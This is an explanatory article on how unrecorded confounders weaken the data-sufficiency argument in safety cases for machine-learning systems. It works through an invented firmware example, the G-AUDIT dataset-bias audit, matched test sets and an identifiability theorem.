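# Unrecorded confounders in the safety argument for training data

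## Data sufficiency cases, confounders and metadata

A neural network gets its behavior from examples rather than from written rules. When an engineer writes a braking function by hand, a reviewer can read the line of code that decides when to brake. A trained network has no such line, so a reviewer assessing its safety has to check, among other things, whether the examples were good enough. The data sufficiency case is the part of the safety argument that argues that the training and test data are good enough for the intended use.

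One threat to that claim is an unrecorded factor that correlates with the correct answer in the collected data but not in operation. A network can learn to respond to this factor, score well in testing, and then fail in operation.

### Where the data fit into a safety argument

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety case as evidence and a clear, defensible argument supporting a claim about a system's safety in a particular operating context. Standards and regulations for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control already require safety cases.

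The claim in their worked example is that a self-driving car's detector shall correctly detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 meters. Evidence, here mostly test results, supports the claim. An assumption is a statement used in the argument without proof, for instance that the engineers who analyzed the whole vehicle gave the detector the right requirement. A defeater is a stated reason why the claim, or the step from the evidence to the claim, might be wrong. For example, "All the test frames came from dry roads" is a defeater even if the test results are good.

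The example belongs to AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. Its six stages run from scoping and safety requirements through data, training and verification to deployment. The data stage produces a small argument whose top claim is that the data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient. This claim depends on two others, that the written data requirements are the right ones and that the data meet them. The first version of the method, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), attaches the data argument to the larger claim that the model satisfies its safety requirements. Test results support that larger claim directly, while the data argument gives a reason to trust the data used for both training and testing.

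If nobody recorded a confounder, the data requirements won't cover it. A team can then verify that the data meet every requirement and still have a dataset in which the confounder reveals the correct answer.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a carmaker trains a network to find pedestrians in camera images for automatic emergency braking. The team has 10,000 images, half of which contain a pedestrian. During collection, the cameras ran two firmware versions, A and B, which process the raw signal slightly differently. Firmware B produced 80% of the pedestrian images and 20% of the others, but nobody recorded the firmware version.

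| | Pedestrian | No pedestrian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware A | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Firmware B | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

Suppose the reason is that the team filmed most of its pedestrian scenes late in the project, after most of the cars had received a firmware update. Someone who saw only the firmware version and answered "pedestrian" for B and "none" for A would label 8,000 of the 10,000 images correctly.

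A firmware update can change how a camera sharpens and compresses its images, so it could plausibly leave a trace in the pixels that a network can use. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested how much information about the camera and image processing remains in the output of 47 image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers. They trained a linear classifier to read camera properties from those numbers, and masked the central 95% of each image so that the subject of the picture could not help. With some encoders, the classifier could still name the manufacturer, out of nine, more than 30% of the time, where guessing would give 11%. For processing steps that the researchers applied themselves to unmasked images, such as JPEG compression and sharpening, accuracy exceeded 80% with the best encoders,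 although people often cannot see the differences. The study did not test firmware versions.

### The properties that AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 require

AMLAS requires data to be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. Relevant data match the system's real surroundings and equipment. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues ask for images like those from the vehicle's own camera, showing signs found on UK roads. Accuracy concerns errors in measurement, preprocessing and labeling; for example, a box drawn around a sign must contain the whole sign. Balance mainly means having enough samples of each class. Completeness means that the samples for every class cover all the features of concern in the operating domain (the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work). For stop signs, Paterson and colleagues list six features (rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration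 and damage), each at three or four levels, and ask for samples of every viable combination, of which there are up to 1,728.

The pedestrian images can pass the first three. They can come from the right camera on the right roads, with faultless labels, and the two classes are equal in size. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a dataset with equal classes may still be unbalanced in some other feature, and they cite a model for acute kidney failure whose training data came 93.6% from male patients. Even a check for balance across firmware versions would find nothing here, since each version produced 5,000 images. The problem appears only when one counts the images by firmware and label together.

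The remaining property is completeness, which is where the York guidance puts the problem. In *Sufficiency of training data*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson give the example of an image set with an inappropriate correlation between the background and the type of animal, and call such a set incomplete. They assess balance by looking at the dataset alone, and completeness by looking at it within the intended operating domain. Confounding seems to belong under completeness, because nobody can tell whether a correlation is inappropriate without asking if it will hold in operation.

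In practice, though, a completeness requirement depends on a list of dimensions. Hawkins and colleagues require data to be complete "with respect to a set of measurable dimensions of the operating domain". Firmware, which is part of the camera's software, would be an odd entry in a list of weather and lighting conditions. Even if the team added it, a check that every combination occurs would still pass, since the dataset has 1,000 pedestrian images from firmware A. The team would have to compare proportions.

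Carmakers have a second set of properties to consider, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually cited as ISO/PAS 8800, offers principles for building an assurance argument for each project, with one clause devoted to data. It does not set detailed requirements for every product, because applications vary too much and the technology changes too fast. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists the nine dataset properties in ISO/PAS 8800: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability.

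Confounding is not among the nine names, and the two closest, completeness and independence, mostly don't cover it. Abbaspour and colleagues explain completeness as requiring that all required data elements, including metadata, have values, and that the data cover the input space, the safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances. A metadata check finds blank cells in existing columns, so it will miss a variable that nobody created a column for. Independence means that information does not leak between datasets through shared sources or collection methods, which matters most for the test data.

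Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) come closer to naming the problem in *Output Type Before Quality*. They derived 19 criteria for safety evidence, including "confounding control", from AMLAS, ISO/PAS 8800 and two older automotive standards. But they put confounding control under hazard identification rather than data management, and they say it generalizes what ISO/PAS 8800 has on Bayesian networks as an analysis technique. That reading is reasonable, but a team that followed only the data clause could still miss confounding control.

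### Confounders and shortcuts

In the strict sense, a confounder is a common cause. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of the tide and the amount of light at night, which vary together because the phase of the moon explains both. Changing the tide would not change the light. In the firmware case, the common cause is the filming schedule. Late filming captured more pedestrians and also used firmware B, but the firmware does not affect whether anyone is standing in the road.

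Machine-learning researchers use "confounder" more loosely. Steinmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* that in some papers the confounder is the misleading feature itself, such as the water behind a waterbird in a photograph. They prefer to reserve the term for common causes. They call the association in the data a spurious correlation, and they say a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on that correlation.

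The looser use of "confounder" is more practical for a data sufficiency case, provided that it stays separate from "shortcut". In this use, a confounder is a factor that is associated with the label in the data, leaves a trace in the input, and may not keep that association in operation. The firmware version is therefore a confounder even though it is not a common cause. A shortcut is a decision rule that a model learns from a confounder instead of from the object or condition it should recognize. The confounder is already present when data collection ends, before any training, and a given network may or may not learn a shortcut from it.

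Networks often learn a misleading cue instead of the real one. Training rewards correct answers regardless of how the network reaches them, and the images and labels don't define what a pedestrian is. Steinmann and colleagues collect several explanations, including that the misleading cue may be simpler to learn or that the real one may be noisier. For example, a pedestrian half hidden behind a parked van at dusk is a noisy signal, whereas a sharpening filter acts on every pixel in the frame.

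The definition also needs its condition about operation, because a correlation can be spurious in the causal sense and still be stable enough to be useful, like the link between tide and moonlight. Steinmann and colleagues distinguish correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds being near water, from those that the sampling created, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures. Either kind can mislead a model. The firmware correlation came from the sampling, so there is no reason to expect it to hold beyond the dataset.

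### Four groups of factors

Metadata are the recorded facts about each sample other than the input and the label, such as site, time, sensor and weather. A team's options for handling a possible confounder depend on whether the dataset has a field for it and, if not, on what anyone knows or can still find out about it.

1. Recorded factors have a value for each image. An audit, meaning a test of whether recorded factors are associated with the label and could be exploited by a model, can cover these.
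2. Known but unrecorded factors are ones that somebody on the team can name but whose values are gone. An engineer may remember that some drivers cleaned the windshield every morning and others did not, with no way of telling which images came from whom.
3. Factors that are unrecorded but recoverable later have no field in the dataset, though a source for the values survives somewhere.
4. The last group holds the factors that nobody has thought of.

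Camera settings are the standard example of a confounder that can be recovered from metadata. Cameras write them into the image file as Exif tags, but Ramos and colleagues note that most datasets leave these tags out. To get a usable collection, they had to download 356,459 photographs from Flickr with the tags included. *Invisible Shortcuts*, a later study by Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), used about 40 million images from a web-scale collection that still had their tags, and found that the settings were unevenly distributed across subjects. For instance, pictures with captions about football tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

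*How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) retells, as a legend, the field's favorite story about a factor nobody thought of. The US military wanted a model that recognized tanks, but the pictures with tanks and the pictures without them were taken on days with different weather, and the model learned the color of the sky. Whether or not this happened, it shows that an unrecorded confounder can be as ordinary as the weather, which anyone could have written down.

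An unrecorded confounder can belong to any of the groups except the first, and it can move between them. The firmware version starts as something nobody thought of. If a camera engineer mentions the update in a meeting, the version becomes known but unrecorded, and if the cars kept a dated log of their updates, the team can recover it. None of this changes the images, but an audit needs the confounder's values, so it can begin only after the team has recovered them.

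### Why a test set from the same collection does not help

A held-out test set is the usual protection against a network that has learned the wrong thing. Suppose the team sets aside 2,000 of its 10,000 images at random. About 1,000 of these show pedestrians, of which about 800 come from firmware B and 200 from firmware A. The test set therefore has the same imbalance as the training set.

Now suppose the network has partly learned the shortcut. It finds 99% of the pedestrians in firmware B images and 80% of those in firmware A images. Its detection rate on the test set is the average of the two, weighted by how often each version occurs among the pedestrian images:

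0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 80% = 95.2%

In operation, the detection rate for each firmware version stays the same, but the share of images from each version changes. If all the cars on the road run firmware A, the detection rate is 80%, so the system misses one pedestrian in five rather than the roughly one in twenty expected from the test. A fleet on firmware B can instead have more false alarms than expected. Suppose the network raises a false alarm on 10% of empty firmware B images and 1% of empty firmware A images. The test gives a false-alarm rate of 2.8%, but the fleet's rate is 10%. False alarms also affect safety, because a car that brakes for no reason risks being hit from behind.

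More test images of the same kind would make the 95.2% figure more precise without correcting it. The statistical margin is roughly 1.3 percentage points either way with 1,000 pedestrian images and about 0.13 with 100,000. This margin covers only the error from sampling the collection, so it does not show how well the collection represents conditions on the road.

The test set still contains evidence of the flaw. Of the 48 pedestrians the network misses, 40 are in the 200 firmware A images and 8 are in the 800 firmware B images. If the test set had a firmware column, an engineer would see miss rates of 20% and 1% and know at once that something was wrong. Without that column, the engineer sees 48 misses in no apparent order and an overall score that looks respectable.

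Stojnić and colleagues produced this effect on purpose. They defined 22 JPEG settings and assigned one to each class of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. They then recompressed the training images so that a chosen share of each class used its assigned setting and the rest used a random one. They trained a network on each version and tested it on both the original test images and test images recompressed by the same scheme as the training set. As the planted correlation grew stronger, accuracy rose on the matching test set and fell on the original one, so a team with only the matching test set would have favored the networks that performed worst on the original images.

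The strongest planted correlations were strong, but with the weakest ones the researchers saw no noticeable drop on the original images. Correlations in ordinary datasets are also often weaker than the strongest planted ones. On Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, ImageNet's own JPEG settings and classes score 0.047, while camera settings and subjects in the web collection score 0.255. The invented firmware table would score 0.6. Scores from tables of different sizes are only roughly comparable, but the firmware example is clearly a stark one, and a real confounder may do less harm while being harder to notice.

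The verification data in AMLAS is a partial safeguard. Hawkins and colleagues want this separate dataset to be gathered with the aim of breaking the model and kept hidden from the developers. Hiding it stops the developers from fitting the network to the test, but does not by itself change the cameras. If the verification team borrows the same cars and films to the same schedule, it will unintentionally reproduce the same table, and the hard cases it adds will come from conditions already known to be hard, such as fog and low light.

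A test set from a different source would help, but the missing field makes one harder to obtain. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a case from online mapping, where cars build a map of the road as they drive. Two widely used datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, include the same places in their training and test portions. When researchers used the recording locations to divide the data again so that the portions covered separate areas, performance dropped significantly. A team that never recorded the firmware version cannot divide its images by firmware, and it has no particular reason to vary the firmware if it collects new ones.

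## How an audit tests a recorded confounder

Suppose the carmaker finds its old update logs and adds a firmware column to the 10,000 pedestrian images. Firmware is now a recorded factor, so the team can audit it.

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for this called G-AUDIT (Generalized Attribute Utility and Detectability-Induced bias Testing). The group, from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, built it on an earlier method from *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023). Both methods examine the dataset before anyone trains the real model. For each sample, they use the input X, the label Y and the recorded value of one factor, A (not firmware A). In the pedestrian example, X is the image, Y is whether it shows a pedestrian, and A is the firmware version.

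A confounder, as defined earlier, is associated with the label and leaves a trace in the input. G-AUDIT measures these two properties separately.

### Utility

Utility is how much knowing a factor tells one about the label. The measure is mutual information:

MI(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, meaning the uncertainty about it before anyone looks at the factor. H(Y|A) is the average uncertainty left after one learns the factor's value. With two equally common labels, H(Y) is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Among the firmware B images 80% show a pedestrian, and among the firmware A images 20% do, so both versions leave the same amount of uncertainty:

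H(Y|A) = −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits

MI(A;Y) ≈ 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits

The firmware version removes a bit more than a quarter of the uncertainty about whether a pedestrian is there. Utility would be zero if each version had produced equal numbers of pedestrian and empty images, and 1 bit if firmware B had produced all the pedestrian images and firmware A all the empty ones. Utility shrinks quickly as the association weakens. A 60/40 split gives only 0.03 bits, although someone guessing from the firmware alone would still be right 60% of the time.

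This step needs only a table of counts. But a factor with many values, such as the exact date, can seem informative by chance when each value covers only a few images. G-AUDIT adjusts its scores for chance and for the entropy of the variables, so its published utilities are not in plain bits. The adjustment would barely change the score in the firmware example, where the factor and the label both split evenly and the sample is large.

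### Detectability

Detectability is how well someone could predict the factor A from the input X alone. To measure it, the auditors train a network, called a surrogate, to make this prediction. They divide the dataset into several parts, train the surrogate on all but one, and use it to predict the factor for the part they left out. They repeat this until every sample has a prediction from a network that did not train on it. The mutual information between the true values A and the predictions Â shows how much of the factor is recoverable.

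The label can distort this measurement. Even if the firmware left no trace, a surrogate could learn to spot pedestrians and answer "firmware B" whenever it saw one, and it would be right for 8,000 of the 10,000 images. Pavlak and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an "invisible artifact" in images of skin lesions. They left the images unchanged and invented a column of values that correlated with malignancy. Networks predicted this column well above chance because they could recognize malignant lesions.

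To avoid this problem, the audit holds the label fixed. In the pedestrian example, the team would train one surrogate on the 5,000 pedestrian images and another on the 5,000 empty ones. Every image in the first set contains a pedestrian, so spotting one doesn't help the surrogate predict the firmware. If the firmware leaves no trace in those images, the surrogate can do no better than answer "firmware B" every time. That answer is right 80% of the time but carries no information because it never varies, which is a good reason to measure information instead of accuracy.

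There is a trap in the last step, however. Drenkow and colleagues describe pooling the predictions of all the surrogates before computing MI(A;Â). If one surrogate always answers "firmware B" for pedestrian images and the other always answers "firmware A" for empty ones, the pooled predictions simply repeat the label, and the score comes out at 0.28 bits with no trace in any image. Training each surrogate on equal numbers from both versions would reduce the problem. A more direct solution is the formula in *Data AUDIT*, which measures the information within each label group:

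CMI(Â;A|Y) = H(Â|Y) − H(Â|A,Y)

With this conditional mutual information, the invisible artifact scored about zero, as it should. The measure still detected real traces, including random noise that Pavlak and colleagues added to images at levels too faint for people to see. It missed the noise only at a level where the surrogate's predictions were no better than chance.

Holding the label fixed is right when the label causes the input, as a pedestrian or a tumor causes part of what the camera records. But sometimes the input causes the label. One of the G-AUDIT datasets contains 5,201 passages from medical records, and annotators judged whether the wording stigmatized the patient, so the text arguably produced the label. Splitting such data by label can create an association that otherwise wouldn't exist. In an example from Drenkow and colleagues, among patients who died, those without trauma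 wounds are more likely to have had a disease, even if wounds and disease are unrelated in the wider population. An auditor who split the data by outcome could therefore find a trace that isn't there. For the medical records, where the causal direction was unclear, the researchers computed detectability both ways and found fairly small differences.

A low detectability score also depends on the surrogate, since another network might have found the trace. In the JPEG experiments by Stojnić and colleagues, training made a large difference. When networks had trained on randomly assigned JPEG settings, a simple classifier using their output identified the settings at close to chance. Networks with the same architecture that had trained on strongly correlated settings retained much more about them, and also became better at detecting traces that nobody had planted, such as the camera's make and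 aperture. A surrogate trained directly on the factor is therefore a fairer test than a general-purpose network whose training did not reward learning it.

### From a score to a possible loss

Neither score measures how badly a model could fail. Drenkow and colleagues warn that the magnitudes are hard to compare across datasets, so there is no fixed threshold above which a factor becomes dangerous. They add a calibration step that converts utility into lost performance.

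The auditors plant an artifact that any network can detect, such as a watermark in a fixed position. At first the artifact agrees with the label in every image. They then weaken this link by reversing the artifact in a random share of the images, and train a model on the real task at each strength of the link. Reversing it in 20% of a balanced dataset would give the same 80/20 split as the firmware example and the same utility of 0.28 bits.

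Each model is tested twice. In the first test, the artifact accompanies the label as it did in training. In the second, the link is fully reversed, so the mark that accompanied malignant lesions in training appears only on benign ones. The estimated worst-case loss for a factor of that utility is the difference between the two results in AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

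A full reversal is harsher than most real changes. For the pedestrian detector, pedestrians would appear only in firmware A images and empty roads only in firmware B images. This would combine the missed pedestrians of a firmware A fleet with the false alarms of a firmware B fleet. No real fleet would have both at those rates, because a car's firmware does not depend on whether a pedestrian is present.

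Drenkow and colleagues call their estimate an approximate upper bound. It is approximate partly because it comes from one planted artifact and one type of model. It also covers only one factor at a time, and two confounders that bias a model in the same direction could together do more harm than is estimated for either alone.

Experiments in *Data AUDIT* support the general relationship. Across 36 combinations of artifact and association strength, the loss in AUC grew with utility. Among artifacts of equal utility, the more detectable ones tended to do more damage. The test for a visible trace missed four combinations, all involving very light JPEG compression, and these had a negligible effect on the models.

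### The skin-lesion audit

The main image dataset in the G-AUDIT study is ISIC 2019, a public collection from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration. Its 25,331 training images are dermoscopic, meaning close-ups through a magnifying instrument that dermatologists hold against the skin. The auditors reduced the diagnoses to malignant or benign and obtained these scores:

| Factor | Utility | Detectability |
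|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Anatomical location | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin color | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the two image dimensions rank highest on both measures. Their utilities are small compared with 0.28. In a balanced dataset with a two-valued factor, a utility of 0.052 would correspond to a split of about 63/37. The calibration still gave a worst-case AUC loss of about 0.2 at these utilities, enough to lower a model from 0.90 to 0.70. That figure assumes a fully detectable factor and a complete reversal, so it is better treated as a reason to investigate than as a forecast.

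A low detectability score can also understate how well a network can detect an attribute. Sex scores only 0.168, but the surrogate predicted it with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false positives) of 0.736, where 1 is perfect. A network could therefore guess a patient's sex fairly well from a picture of a mole. This would barely help it predict malignancy in this dataset, where sex and malignancy are almost unrelated.

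Skin color shows the same pattern more clearly, with moderate detectability and no measurable utility. A model is therefore unlikely to use it as a shortcut to the diagnosis in these data. The model could still work less well on some skin colors, because a group with few images can have poor results without any shortcut.

A factor can rank high in the table without being a confounder. Age affects the risk of skin cancer, so a model that picks up signs of age may be using legitimate information, and someone with medical knowledge has to judge whether it is. It is much harder to think of a medical reason why the height of an image file should matter.

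### Image size as a stand-in for the clinic

The auditors resized and cropped every picture to the same dimensions before giving it to the surrogate, yet the surrogate recovered the original height and width with detectability near 0.9. Either the resizing left traces of the original resolution, or the surrogate detected something correlated with it, such as the camera or the clinic.

The clinic is a likely explanation because ISIC 2019 combines images from three sources. Images from HAM10000 measure 600 × 450 pixels, while those from MSK vary in resolution, according to *Analysis of skin lesion images with deep learning* (Steppan and Hanke, 2021). Images from BCN20000 measure 1024 × 1024, according to *Bilinear-Convolutional Neural Network Using a Matrix Similarity-based Joint Loss Function* (2024). *BCN20000* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2019) reports that all the BCN20000 images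 come from one hospital in Barcelona and date from 2010 to 2016, so the year can also point to the source. The nearly equal utilities of year, height and width may well reflect the same difference between sources.

ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes a skin-cancer dataset from two clinics, one treating mainly high-risk patients and the other a general dermatology practice with far fewer cancers. The clinics used different cameras, and one regularly placed rulers in its photographs. A network trained on such a dataset could learn to associate a camera or a ruler with cancer. When Pavlak and colleagues audited HAM10000, which also has two source sites, they had a column for the source. The audit ranked source as the greatest concern, ahead of skin color, rulers and ink markings.

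ISIC's 2019 metadata had no column for the camera. For the test images, ISIC lists age, sex and general anatomic site. A later table, *isic2016 2020 metadata*, has 26 columns, including one for the institution that supplied each image but none for the camera model. A team could therefore look up the institution and test it directly as a confounder, but image size remains one of the few clues to the camera.

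Image size is a proxy here, a recorded or measurable factor that varies with an unrecorded one. How much of the problem a proxy reveals depends on how it relates to the hidden factor. Image size is a consequence of the clinic, because the clinic's equipment determines it. If size is related to the diagnosis only through the clinic, its mutual information with the diagnosis cannot exceed the clinic's, because information about the diagnosis can be lost between the clinic and the image size but not added. The proxy then understates the problem, possibly by a lot. Suppose 70% of firmware B images and 30% of firmware A images have a certain JPEG setting, whether or not they show a pedestrian. An audit of that setting would find a utility of only 0.04 bits, against 0.28 for the firmware itself, and a busy team might ignore it.

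A proxy that lies upstream of the hidden factor gives a stronger signal. In the pedestrian example, the filming schedule caused the link between firmware and label, so the recording date would have a utility of at least 0.28 bits. A team with dates but no firmware column could have noticed this and asked what else changed in the cars around that time. It could also have collected equal numbers of pedestrian and empty images on each date, which would have removed the firmware link even if nobody knew about the firmware. But the team might have correctly attributed the date's utility to the filming schedule and looked no further.

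Missing values can be proxies too. In an intensive-care dataset of 34,386 patient records, Drenkow and colleagues gave missing measurements their own columns, such as "temperature missing", and these were among the most detectable potential shortcuts. For the skin images, they excluded every image with a missing attribute. If one clinic tends to leave a field blank, this removes many of its images from the audit and can hide a difference between clinics.

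None of this works for a hidden factor that is unrelated to every available field. If the firmware had varied at random from car to car, with no connection to the date, JPEG setting or any other recorded field, no proxy would have revealed it.

### Matched test sets

G-AUDIT examines data, so it can show that a shortcut is available but not that a particular model uses it. Testing a finished model requires a different method. The classic example is *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019), which used about 23,600 hip X-rays from a New York hospital system. Its model reached an AUC of 0.78 on an ordinary test set.

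The researchers tried to predict 19 variables other than fracture from the X-rays alone, and did better than chance on all of them. These were five patient variables (sex, age, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 hospital variables, including the scanner model, which they identified almost perfectly. A model that used only the hospital variables predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the X-ray image did not improve it.

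To find out how much of the image model's performance came from such factors, Badgeley and colleagues left the model unchanged and built matched test sets. They paired each of the 207 test images that showed fractures with the non-fracture image whose recorded variables were most similar. In these sets, knowing the scanner or the patient's age no longer helps much in predicting who has a fracture.

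| Variables matched | AUC |
|---|---|
| None (randomly chosen non-fracture images) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient variables | 0.67 |
| Patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

With everything matched, the model did no better than guessing (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). The researchers concluded that it had mainly predicted fractures indirectly, through the associated variables. The matched patients without fractures were older on average, and their X-rays may have been harder to read, which could explain some of the decline but seems unlikely to explain all of it.

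The model was simple even for its time. It reduced each X-ray to 299 × 299 pixels and trained on only 572 fracture images, so the result is weak evidence of how often current systems depend on confounders. The table's second row shows that matching only on age and sex, which nearly every medical dataset contains, lowered the AUC from 0.77 to 0.76. A team that stopped there might reasonably have concluded that confounding was not a problem. The same model failed completely once the researchers also matched on variables that many datasets lack. They noted that the largest public radiology datasets had no image acquisition settings or hospital variables.

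They then ran the same test on a model that another group had developed in Adelaide, Australia. Its AUC was 0.99 on both a randomly chosen test set and the fully matched one. There are good reasons to think this model recognized fractures. It had about twice as many training images, a higher share of fractures, and a first step that cropped the picture to the hip joint at much higher resolution. But the matching was less complete, because fewer variables were available. A shortcut alone could explain an AUC of 0.99 only if some unmatched factor tracked fractures almost perfectly, which is hard to imagine. A smaller contribution from an unmatched factor is entirely possible, and the test could not have revealed it.

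### What a clean audit supports

A clean audit supports roughly this claim: for each factor on a stated list, either its association with the label in this dataset was below a stated level, or a named surrogate could not recover it from the input. A matched test supports the claim that a model's score did not fall materially when the testers balanced the listed variables. A safety argument can cite both claims as evidence against specific confounders.

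The claim about the data holds only for the factors as the team recorded and grouped them. If half the entries in the firmware column were wrong, the measured utility would shrink, perhaps to nothing. Coarse groups can have the same effect, for instance if a trace is specific to one month but the column records only the year.

The audit also tests factors one at a time, so it can miss a pair that is informative only in combination. Suppose firmware B produced 80% of the pedestrian images by day but 20% at night, with the opposite pattern for empty images and equal numbers of images by day and night. The two patterns cancel over the whole dataset, so the firmware's utility is zero. A network that can detect both the daylight and the firmware trace could still use the combination. G-AUDIT rules this case out by assuming faithfulness, which means that a real relationship produces nonzero mutual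 information. That assumption may matter in practice. In the hip data, four of the 19 variables had no significant association with fracture overall, but each had one on at least one scanner.

An audit can also miss weak associations. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combined more than 20 shortcut detection methods in one toolkit and tested 12 of them on artificial data. Three methods flagged every dataset, including those with no shortcut. Requiring at least seven methods to agree eliminated the false alarms, but it would also have missed the weakest planted shortcut, which only five methods flagged.

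A clean result also doesn't show that a model relies on the right evidence. Shao (2026), in *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, makes this point about text benchmarks, where a system has to answer from a supplied passage. In one constructed dataset, metadata alone predicted the outputs only moderately well, with a score of 0.643. Yet swapping the passages between items changed none of the outputs, so they did not depend on the passages. The equivalent check for the pedestrian detector would be to remove the pedestrian from an image and see whether the detection disappears.

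All these limits concern factors that have a column, and the audit gives no result for a factor without one. Calculating utility means counting how often each value of A occurs with each label. The surrogate needs values of A to learn from, and matching needs them to find similar images. A team can plant an artificial watermark without knowing any real confounder, but it needs the real factor's utility to read a loss from the calibration. Every detector in the newer toolkit by Cajas and colleagues also requires A as an input, along with the labels and the network's internal representation of each sample.

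Suppose the team had lost the firmware column of the table and remembered only that each version produced 5,000 images. The team could not calculate the utility from those totals alone. It would be zero if the pedestrian images were split evenly between the versions, 0.28 bits under the actual split, and 1 bit if firmware B had produced every pedestrian image. Recovering the missing column from the images and labels alone would take additional assumptions.

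## What can be found when a factor was never recorded

Suppose the carmaker's update logs are permanently lost. The images may still contain a trace of the firmware. But Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that, without further assumptions or information, an algorithm cannot in general single out such a trace as suspicious from the images and labels alone.

### Two explanations for the same data

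The task in the example is to predict a label Y from two features, X₁ and X₂, all of which are either 0 or 1. X₁ stands for the shape of a handwritten digit and X₂ for its color. Half the data come from one environment and half from another, where an environment is a set of conditions such as a site or a period. Nobody recorded which sample came from which environment. The pooled data look like this:

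| Shape (X₁) | Color (X₂) | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|
| Matches Y | Matches Y | 0.6375 |
| Matches Y | Differs from Y | 0.1125 |
| Differs from Y | Matches Y | 0.2125 |
| Differs from Y | Differs from Y | 0.0375 |

Suppose that shape is the stable feature and matches the label 75% of the time in both environments. Color matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, which averages 85%. Given the label, the two features vary independently, so the shares are simple products:

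0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375

0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125

0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125

0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375

Suppose instead that color matches the label 85% of the time in both environments, while shape matches it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Shape then averages 75%, so the products and the table are the same as before. More data of the same kind would only make the estimates of those four numbers more precise.

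Yet the two cases need different models. On the pooled data, the best rule is to follow the color, because when the features disagree, color is right nearly twice as often as shape. This rule is right 85% of the time, and it will stay that accurate in a new environment if color is the stable feature, but its accuracy could fall to almost any level if color is the unstable one. Someone who knew which environment each example came from could tell the cases apart by counting how often each feature matches the label in each environment.

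Theorem 1 in *ZIN* generalizes the example. It assumes that a structural causal model generated the data, meaning a set of equations in which each variable depends on its causes and on noise. The stable features, X_v, are the direct causes of the label, and the rest, X_s, are spurious. The data come from several environments but have no environment labels, and the spurious features occur together with the label, which the theorem writes as P(X_s,Y) ≠ 0. Under these conditions, there is always another division of the features into "stable" and "spurious" that generates the same distribution P(X,Y) but puts at least one spurious feature in the "stable" set.

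Lin and colleagues also tested this on images. In CMNIST, an existing dataset of colored digits, shape is the stable feature. They built a counterpart, MCOLOR, in which color is stable. In the test images for both datasets, the unstable feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Environment labels | Test accuracy, shape stable | Test accuracy, color stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
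| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

LfF (learning from failures) gives extra weight to examples that a simpler network gets wrong. EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) guesses the environments from the behavior of an ordinarily trained model, then looks for features that are stable across them. Each of the three methods without environment labels failed badly on one of the two datasets, CMNIST or MCOLOR. EIIL relied on shape in both, which was right for CMNIST but wrong for MCOLOR, so a test on CMNIST alone would have missed the failure. IRM (invariant risk minimization), which had the labels, worked on both.

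The theorem is about what can be determined from the data alone, but engineers know things that are not in the data. If someone showed them the firmware's sharpening pattern, they would know at once that it does not cause people to be in the road. So a search tool only has to show a feature to someone who can judge whether it is spurious, which is easier than proving that it is, but still hard.

### Extra information that separates the explanations

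Lin and colleagues show that an auxiliary variable Z, such as the time or place of recording, can take the place of environment labels. Their method learns to divide the samples into groups according to Z, choosing the division ρ(Z) that makes unstable features easiest to detect. It then penalizes the model for using features whose relation to the label changes between groups.

This works under two conditions, stated here with the same entropy H as in the audit:

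H(Y|X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y|X_v) for every division ρ

H(Y|X_s) − H(Y|X_s, ρ(Z)) ≥ C > 0 for at least one division ρ, for each spurious feature

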